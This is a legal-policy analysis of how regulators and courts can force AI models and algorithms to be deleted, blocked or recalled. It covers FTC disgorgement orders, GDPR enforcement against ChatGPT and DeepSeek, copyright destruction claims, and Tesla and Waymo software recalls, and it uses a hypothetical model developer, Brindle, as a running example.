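The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires an online service that is aimed at children under 13, or that knows it has users under 13, to tell parents what information it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. The FTC can also seek a fine for a first offence. In the WW case, the Justice Department filed the complaint and a settlement in federal court, and a judge approved the settlement.

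The table compares the first three orders, using the FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, its *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, and the terms of the WW settlement.

| | Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Everalbum (2021) | WW and Kurbo (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to delete | The Facebook data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from it | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with app users' biometric information | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with children's personal information from the Kurbo programme |
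| Deadline for the algorithms | 10 days after the order took effect | 90 days after the FTC issued the order | 90 days after the court entered the order |
| Proof | A sworn statement within 30 days of the order taking effect | A sworn statement within 90 days, and a compliance report after a year | A sworn statement within 90 days |
| Time from conduct to order | About five years | Almost four years from the first use of the photos in training, less than two from the last | About eight years from the launch of the app |

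### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a consulting firm that profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, on an app that paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and asked for access to their Facebook data. Half refused at first. The app then promised not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but still collected users' Facebook IDs, which identify their profiles.

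Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, which added 50 to 65 million people who had never seen the survey. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict users' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. This let him score the friends too, and the firm matched the scores with voter records.

Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint. The FTC therefore treated the allegations as true and issued its order on 25 November 2019 without a settlement. Kogan and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and also had to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it.

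The order probably had little effect on a bankrupt firm, but it gave the FTC a model to follow. Slaughter said it "lays the groundwork" for more creative remedies in digital markets, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

The case also shows that a promise to delete data can be unreliable. In December 2015, after press reports, Facebook demanded that Kogan, the firm and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections, an affiliated company, certified that they had. Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it. The FTC therefore ordered Cambridge Analytica to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, and permanently banned the company from benefiting from the data.

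### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017 it added a feature, on by default, that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company then combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. It did this four times between September 2017 and August 2019.

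Everalbum discarded the first two results and sent the third to a federal laboratory for accuracy testing. It used the fourth in the app and in face recognition services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the Everalbum settlement was the first to require a company to delete intellectual property it had developed with unlawfully obtained data. Kogan and Nix had accepted similar terms in 2019, but Everalbum was an operating company that stood to lose a product.

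The order also went further than the violations the FTC had charged. The complaint's two counts charged Everalbum with misleading users about their control over face recognition and with falsely promising to delete photos when people closed their accounts. Neither covered training on the photos. The misleading help page dated from July 2018, after Everalbum had compiled the first three training sets. For the fourth, it used only photos from people who had turned face recognition on, and it never used photos from closed accounts.

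The FTC still had a reasonable complaint about the fourth set, because the pop-up asking for users' agreement mentioned only automatic albums. Someone who clicked "yes" had not knowingly agreed to help build a security product. But the order required Everalbum to delete every model it had built with any Ever user's biometric information, whatever that user had agreed to, though the company could keep face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face, if the users expressly consented.

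Everalbum might have argued in court that the deception contributed little to the models, but it gave up that right by settling. It did not admit the allegations. The settlement became final in May 2021, according to Orrick's *FTC settles with photo app developer over its facial recognition technology* (2021).

Ashkan Soltani, a former FTC chief technologist, called the deletion requirement a "significant precedent", as Sorenson reported in Harvard's law and technology journal. The requirement showed what the FTC would ask for, but a settlement does not bind a court in a later case.

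The company shut Ever down in September 2020, before the settlement, and renamed itself Paravision a year later. Paravision confirmed in its compliance report that it had filed the required deletion statements on time. It also reported that the technology it now sold was not trained on data from Ever. Its images came from public datasets, consenting employees, and suppliers outside the United States and Europe who were required by contract to get consent.

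If the FTC's account of the fourth training set was right, Paravision must have replaced the models by then. The company still described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world, so losing the old models had apparently not ruined its business.

The main public evidence of deletion is therefore the company's own statement. Lying to the FTC would be perjury, and the order let officials demand records and interview willing staff, but it did not require an outside expert to check the company's computers.

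### WW and Kurbo

Kurbo was a free weight-loss app that its maker marketed from 2014 for children and teenagers aged 8 to 17, according to Consumer Protection Connection's *WW International to Pay with $1.5 Million Fine for Alleged COPPA Violations*. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, bought Kurbo in 2018. The app collected details such as children's weight, height, meals and exercise.

The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Kurbo had not properly informed parents or obtained their consent. They argued that its age check encouraged children to lie about their date of birth. Kurbo also kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked for its removal, according to Millar and Marshall, lawyers who analysed the order.

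A federal court approved the settlement with WW and Kurbo on 3 March 2022. The companies had to pay $1.5 million and delete the unlawfully collected data within 30 days, as well as any algorithms built with it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* explains that the FTC had not used this remedy in a children's privacy case before.

The case for deletion was stronger against Kurbo than against Everalbum. COPPA forbids collecting children's data without parental consent, so any algorithm Kurbo built with that data came directly from the violation. But the order did not identify particular algorithms, so the companies had to work out which ones it covered.

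### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and Rite Aid used it disproportionately in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy or trained its staff properly, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

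The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and videos of customers, along with any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. The settlement came 11 years after Rite Aid started using the technology and three years after it stopped.

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to careless use of the technology, while in earlier cases it had objected to how companies got or kept people's data. Deletion therefore removed the products of a harmful system, and the ban stopped the company from starting again.

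The FTC also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images they held and any algorithms they had built with those images. The earlier orders had no equivalent. Such a requirement could matter a great deal for AI, because if Brindle shared the stolen medical records with another developer, deleting Brindle-2 would leave that developer's model intact.

### Would the remedy fit a general-purpose model?

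Suppose Brindle trained Brindle-2 on 10 trillion words, and 5 million of them, or one in every two million, came from the stolen medical records. Brindle-2 would still have been developed "in part" with the records, so an order worded like Everalbum's would require Brindle to delete the model within 90 days, and Oakwell's schools would lose their homework helper.

Slaughter's comparison with ill-gotten money is less convincing here. Kogan could not have built his algorithm without the Facebook data, so deleting the algorithm took away what the deception had produced. Brindle-2 would be nearly as good without the medical records, so if it were deleted, Brindle would lose a product whose value came almost entirely from lawful data.

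There is still a good argument for the strict rule. If the FTC had to show how much the stolen records improved Brindle-2, it would probably fail, because it is hard to trace a model's abilities to particular documents. A rule that ignored small amounts would also favour the largest developers, because the more lawful data a company had, the more stolen data it could add without consequences. A model that repeats passages from its training data might also reveal a patient's diagnosis, however few words the records contributed.

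The rule's main weakness is that the company's loss depends on the model's value and hardly at all on how badly the company behaved. An engineer at Brindle might have copied the records knowing they were stolen, or Brindle might have collected them by accident from a public website where a thief had posted them. The wording of the Everalbum order applies equally to both cases, provided the FTC can establish a violation.

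A 2021 LexBlog post raised the opposite worry, that the remedy would be too gentle on large companies because they could rebuild one or two lost models in days or weeks, while smaller competitors could not. That made sense when training cost hundreds of thousands or a few million dollars. But nobody could replace a model above the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold in two weeks, so a deletion order against a frontier model could now be very expensive even for a large company.

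A better order would depend on whether the company knew about the tainted data, whether the model reveals it, and how many customers rely on the model. Brindle might have to stop using the records at once and train a replacement model within a year, with a large payment if it missed the deadline. It might avoid retraining if engineers could reliably remove the records' influence from the existing model. But the strict order would be easier to justify if Brindle had deliberately stolen most of its training data.

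What happened to later models would also depend on the wording of the order. If Brindle built Brindle-3 by training Brindle-2 further, the stolen records would have helped to develop both, and the Everalbum wording would probably cover both. It is less clear whether that wording would cover a model trained only on Brindle-2's answers. The Cambridge Analytica order more broadly covered any "information or work product" that originated even partly from the data. Read literally, that might include the answers themselves.

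Finding the tainted data would be harder too. The FTC could describe each of Everalbum's four training sets, including the dates and the rules for selecting photos, but a company that has collected text from millions of websites may not know that it has the medical records. Its executives could then swear in good faith, but wrongly, that they had deleted every affected model.

### The FTC's policy since 2025

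President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review all its final orders and consent decrees and, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That review covers the deletion orders. Cancelling one would end the company's remaining duties but would not restore models it had already destroyed. The Cambridge Analytica order runs until at least November 2039.

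In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving users the means to write fake reviews, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. The agency's new leadership concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5. It relied on an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, who had argued against treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

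The Rytr decision doesn't directly undermine the deletion orders, because Rytr's case was about what users might do with the product, whereas Everalbum and Kurbo were accused of breaking the law themselves. If Brindle lied to patients to get their records, the FTC could still charge it with deception. But a company facing the deletion of a frontier model could readily argue that this would unduly burden innovation, and the FTC's own instructions would support that argument.

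The FTC has shown more interest in what companies claim about AI. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. It reasoned that customers expect a system to aim for the truth, so a company may deceive them if it gives the system other goals without telling them clearly. Destroying the model would be an odd remedy, because a prominent notice could correct the deception.

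Recent cases follow the same pattern. The FTC accused a media company and two marketing firms of falsely claiming that their "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements based on people's conversations. Under the proposed settlements, the media company would pay $880,000, the marketing firms would pay $25,000 each, and all three would have to stop making false claims about the service. DiResta, a consumer protection lawyer, also describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which the FTC accused of deceiving small businesses about how much they would earn.

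After these cases, the FTC can still demand deletion, but it is unlikely to do so against a frontier developer. It would need evidence that the company had obtained its data unlawfully or deceptively, and it would have to seek a remedy that its current policy discourages. A company with billions of dollars at stake would also have more reason than Everalbum did to challenge that remedy in court.

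## Can privacy or copyright law force a model to be blocked or deleted?

Most of the companies in the FTC's deletion cases agreed to the terms. A European data protection authority can ban a service from handling people's data without the company's agreement, and the company has to obey unless a court intervenes. Italy's authority imposed such a ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot for the whole country. Copyright owners can ask a judge to order the destruction of unlawful copies, and some argue that a model is such a copy.

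### What a data protection authority can order

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to collect or use this data. The rules also bind companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

Each EU country has an authority that enforces the GDPR. Article 58(2) lets it do several things that could affect a model:

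- under point (d), order a company to bring its use of data into line with the law, in a specified way and by a deadline;
- under point (f), limit the company's use of data, temporarily or definitively, up to a complete ban;
- under point (g), order the company to erase personal data.

The authority can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Brindle that could mean €80 million, more than the AI Act's maximum fine for refusing to recall Brindle-2.

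Article 58(2) does not mention AI models. A ban still works well against a chatbot such as Brindle Chat, which cannot run without processing its users' accounts and whatever they type. Erasure is harder to apply because the GDPR gives people rights over their data, not over software built with it.

### When the model itself may have to go

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, what should happen to a model that a company has trained unlawfully. National authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is guidance, and the authorities should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate.

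According to the EDPB, an authority that finds that a company trained a model unlawfully can fine the company, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the company could fix the problem in another way, such as by retraining the model.

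Proportionality depends on the risks to the people whose data the company used, the gravity of the breach, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. A European authority would probably first tell Brindle to remove the small batch of stolen medical records from its dataset and retrain. Erasing Brindle-2 would be easier to justify if the model repeated patients' diagnoses and Brindle could not prevent this.

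Medical records are a problem for Brindle, though, because the GDPR generally forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data. If a company collects such a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item without an exception makes processing the entire set unlawful. Brindle would therefore need to show that it could find the records and remove them.

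Oakwell might also have a problem. The EDPB expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully, and to check more carefully when its use of the model creates more risk. If an authority or a court had already ruled against Brindle, Oakwell could hardly claim ignorance.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

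A company facing an erasure order could argue that the weights contain no personal data to erase. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view in a discussion paper of July 2024. Training breaks text into fragments and turns them into statistical relationships between numbers, so nobody can open the model file and find an entry about a particular person. On this view, a company that broke the law when training a model can still lawfully keep and run it.

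The EDPB says that information encoded by a machine can still relate to a person, even though models usually contain no separate records that somebody could pick out. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and researchers have sometimes extracted it. A model can also produce such data by accident in an ordinary conversation.

The EDPB therefore has authorities assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals, or of getting it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the company must supply the evidence. Some models never qualify, such as one trained on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it.

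The EDPB's test seems the better reading of the law, because a model that reliably outputs a patient's diagnosis contains that diagnosis for the patient's purposes. But the Hamburg view is stronger for most people mentioned in a very large training set, because the model may never reproduce their names.

If Brindle trained Brindle-2 unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Brindle could still be fined for the training. The FTC's Everalbum order made no exception for anonymised models.

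### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed a temporary limit on OpenAI on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. According to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, the main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, that it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its algorithms, and that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

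The Garante's president acted alone because of the urgency, and the full panel ratified his decision nine days later. The limit covered only the data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users there, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it was complying.

OpenAI asked for a meeting within days and held a video call with the Garante on 5 April. On 11 April the authority set its terms, which the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists in full. To get the ban suspended, OpenAI had to do seven things by 30 April, including:

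- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data in training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people in Italy object to the use of their data for training;
- let them have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or on its own legitimate interests;
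- ask users in Italy for their age and keep out those who said they were minors.

The Garante also demanded a plan for proper age verification and a public information campaign, with later deadlines. OpenAI met enough of the terms for ChatGPT to return to Italy at the end of April, about four weeks after it went offline there. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had promised a more visible privacy policy and a new form for EU citizens to opt out of having their data used for training.

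No authority ordered OpenAI to delete or retrain a model. The Garante had found no legal basis for the training, but its terms left the resulting models in place. People could refuse future use of their data. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on the case, argues that the ban nevertheless worked, because within weeks it forced OpenAI to change a product with hundreds of millions of users. The point about speed is fair, since the Garante did not have to finish an evaluation and then give OpenAI time to comply, as an authority must under Article 79 of the AI Act.

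### The fine that a court annulled

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it trained the models behind ChatGPT, and that it had not carried out the information campaign ordered in 2023.

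The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the same court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no jurisdiction. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across borders answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI had no recognised EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, holding that a case stays open until an authority takes a final decision, so the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland, as other national authorities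 had done.

The judgment helps companies under investigation, because a foreign developer can apparently change its regulator partway through a case by opening an office in another EU country before the final decision. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the outcome procedural but says that in practice it amounts to a defeat on the merits for the Garante. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the ruling came out.

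The ruling matters less for a quick ban. The judge pointed out that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when it urgently needs to protect people's rights, even if another country's authority leads the case. So the Garante could probably still block ChatGPT in Italy in an emergency, but Ireland's authority would normally have to impose any longer ban.

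The Irish authority has preferred putting pressure on companies to imposing bans. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. The case ended in September when X agreed to stop permanently. The commentary mentions no order to delete a Grok model.

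### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The authority sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the authority imposed a "definitive" limit on DeepSeek's use of data about people in Italy, with immediate effect.

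The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) is based on poor answers to the authority's questions, an English-only privacy policy that did not give a legal basis for each use of data, the storage of data in China, and the lack of an EU representative. Unlike the ChatGPT case, it does not depend on how the model was trained. Disobeying the order carries criminal penalties, but these may do little to deter a company based in Hangzhou.

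It is unclear how well the ban worked. DeepSeek had already chosen to withdraw its app before the order, while the website still worked for people who had registered. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary said in March 2026 that the ban continued and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from Italy. But in December 2025 Italy's competition authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to warn users, in Italian, that its answers may be wrong. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a permanent banner below the box where users type their questions, which suggests that some people in Italy could still use the service.

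The order also covered only the DeepSeek service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so an Italian company could download one and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a milder approach. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 after the commission raised concerns about its data handling. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its practices. Existing users could keep using the app, so this was closer to a withdrawal than a recall.

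In January 2025 the Korean commission also ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model. The commission found that Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app, had passed its users' data to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for a payment. Like Kogan's personality algorithm, the model was a narrow tool that owed its value to the disputed data.

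### Destroying copies under American copyright law

Copyright law offers a more direct route to destruction. Under section 503(b) of title 17 of the US Code, a court that gives final judgment for a copyright owner may order the destruction of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights. It may also order the destruction of "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

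A model could come under the section in two ways. If the weights contain a novel, the model may itself be an unlawful copy. If the model can reproduce the novel on request, it may be an article for making copies, like a printing plate. Brindle would reply that a printing plate can only print one work, whereas Brindle-2 does many other things. In either case, the judge would have discretion and could award money instead.

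In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the best-known case so far, a group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that autumn for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy any Claude model, which the authors had little basis to demand after the fair use ruling.

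When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it sought the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. To obtain that order, the newspaper would first have to defeat the fair use defence and then persuade the judge that damages or a licence fee would not be enough. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order destruction only at final judgment, so a request like this can remain in a complaint for years without affecting the model.

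### Is a model a copy?

Courts in London and Munich gave different answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside the UK, and argued that supplying the model in the UK meant dealing in an infringing copy. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

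In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The regional court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that fixing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed there only as numerical values.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics almost word for word, while the London court was dealing with a model that, on the evidence before it, did not contain the photographs. A court applying both rulings might say that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised. The EDPB's test for personal data works in much the same way. Both rulings came from first-instance courts, and the losing sides set out to challenge them,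 so neither settles the law.

Even under the Munich court's reasoning, a model would not automatically have to be destroyed. German law lets a copyright owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate. Destroying a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of nine songs would surely be disproportionate if OpenAI could block the lyrics or remove them through further training.

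### Dangerous models with lawful data

Suppose Brindle trained Brindle-2 entirely on licensed text containing no personal data, and amateurs are using it to attack hospitals. Copyright law is no help, because nobody's copyright has been infringed. Even if a publisher had a good claim, it could settle for money and let the model keep running.

A data protection authority might still find a fault with Brindle Chat, such as an incomplete privacy notice, and use it to block the service within a day. But Brindle could end the ban by rewriting the notice. The authority would struggle to use the hospitals as a reason to keep the chatbot offline, since the EDPB's list of factors concerns the people whose data the company has processed. The EDPB's opinion leaves other dangers to the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

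Privacy law is much more useful when the harm consists of misusing somebody's data, as when a model imitates a particular person's voice or an app undresses people in photographs. Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* notes that in October 2025 the Garante provisionally limited the use of Italians' data by Clothoff, one such app. The limit came more than a year before the AI Act's ban on such systems began to apply.

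In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000. Users of the service, including minors, chat with invented characters. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante found weaknesses in the protection of minors and in age checks, as well as late paperwork. The report mentions no order to block the service.

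## What do recalls of cars and medical devices teach?

Recall law applies to products that are dangerous, unlike privacy and copyright orders, which depend on how a company obtained its data. American regulators have for years applied recall law to the software that steers cars.

A recall in American car law is usually milder than a recall under the AI Act. The carmaker normally repairs the car and the owner keeps driving it, whereas a recall under the AI Act takes a system back from its users or disables it. The American car recall is closer to the mitigation that the European Commission can request from a model's provider.

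### How a car recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, runs the car recall system, but the law puts the first duty on the carmaker. Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the department and the owners, buyers and dealers. This duty applies even if there has been no crash and no official has asked the maker to act.

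If the maker does not act, NHTSA can force a recall in three steps:

1. It makes an initial decision that the car has a safety defect, sends the maker the information behind that decision and publishes a notice.
2. It gives the maker, and anyone else with an interest, a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety.
3. It makes a final decision and orders the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect.

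A maker can also ask for an exemption on the ground that the defect is inconsequential for safety.

The remedy is free for any car whose first owner bought it within the previous 15 years. Section 30120 of the U.S. Code lets the maker choose to repair the car, replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. A maker that fails to repair a car adequately within a reasonable time, normally 60 days after the owner brings it in, must replace it or refund the price. Dealers may not hand over a new car until the defect is repaired. Rental companies must stop renting out affected cars within 24 hours of the notice, or 48 hours if it covers more than 5,000 of their cars.

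The maker then reports on its progress every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. NHTSA publishes the share of cars that makers have fixed. It can also hold a hearing on whether a maker has met its duty to remedy the defect, and order the maker to do more.

Makers usually announce a recall before NHTSA reaches a final decision, and they call it voluntary. It is voluntary only in the sense that NHTSA did not have to order it, since a maker that has decided in good faith that its cars have a safety defect is legally obliged to recall them.

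### Tesla's software recalls

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA raised concerns with Tesla about Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The agency asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the form that a maker files with NHTSA, covers 362,758 cars and describes four situations in which the system might break traffic laws, such as by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla knew of no deaths or injuries.

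NHTSA had found the problem in its own tests, according to Michigan Public (2023). Tesla agreed to the recall on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". But its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, stated that Tesla had decided a safety defect existed. A maker can dispute NHTSA's reasoning in its filing, but it has to acknowledge the defect to its customers.

The second recall was much larger. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer, the steering part of the Autopilot driver-assistance package, encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Over the next two years the agency widened the inquiry to include whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed that December, covers 2,031,220 cars. As before, Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled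 the cars.

The defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and it treated weak safeguards against that misuse as a defect in the car, whether or not the steering malfunctioned. A regulator could reason the same way about a chatbot whose filters are easy to bypass.

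Tesla fixed both problems by sending software updates over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists about 90% of the Autopilot cars as fixed by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. It lists no owner as unreachable.

### Did the Autopilot fix work?

Those figures show how many cars received the update, but not whether it made them safer. NHTSA soon had doubts about that. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* records that in April 2024 the agency closed the Autopilot investigation because of the recall and at the same time opened a new inquiry into the remedy.

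Twenty cars had crashed with the update installed. Nine hit a vehicle, object or person in their path, six lost grip on the road, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept running.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) also reports that the agency's test centre compared cars with and without the update while the camera was covered, and found no difference in when driver warnings began. One part of the fix, which makes the car slow down more noticeably when the driver overrides the steering, was off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Fortune (2024) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who doubted that much analysis lay behind the remedy.

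Some crashes would happen even if the fix worked well, so twenty among two million cars do not prove that it failed. A working fix should make Autopilot crashes rarer per mile driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. As far as public reports show, the agency had not announced a conclusion by 6 December 2026.

The inquiry also covered updates that Tesla had issued outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced that the agency would look into why the recall did not include them. If a maker can repair a safety defect without filing a recall, owners may never learn of the defect, and nobody has to report how many cars were repaired.

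NHTSA does sometimes accept such repairs. In April 2026 it closed an inquiry, covering about 2.59 million Teslas, into a feature that lets owners move their parked cars by phone. Tesla had improved the feature with several updates. The incidents were mostly slow collisions with objects such as garage doors, and nobody was hurt, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that typically precedes a possible recall.

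### Waymo's recalls and California's permit

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driverless taxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo had already stopped freeway trips in May, and it resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

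The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

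NHTSA bears the burden of proof when it orders a recall, while California can put that burden on the company. NHTSA must hear the maker's arguments and then decide that a defect exists. In California, Waymo needs a permit to operate, and the state did not have to wait for the company to agree to a recall before banning it from freeways. The ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

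The restriction was also narrow. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Although the DMV has no authority outside California, Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. California treated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, more severely, suspending its permits after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Cruise then recalled its cars.

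Waymo filed two more recalls days after the freeway ban became public, one again over closed lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. Waymo had also recalled cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and in May 2026 for driving into floods.

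That makes at least five recalls in a year, all of the same automated driver. Each dealt with a situation that the software had handled badly, and none could show that it would handle the next unusual situation well. Recall law works better for a faulty brake pad, because replacing the part removes the defect. A general-purpose model is used in a far wider range of situations than a taxi, so a regulator that required one repair at a time could go on requiring them indefinitely.

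Waymo is a closer match for a frontier developer than Tesla. Tesla's customers own their cars, while Waymo runs its own fleet, much as Brindle runs Brindle-2 on its own servers. Waymo could stop every car from using freeways without asking anyone, but it had trouble making a repair that worked.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also leaves most recalls to the makers. A device recall can mean correcting the device, for example with a software update or new instructions, or removing it from use.

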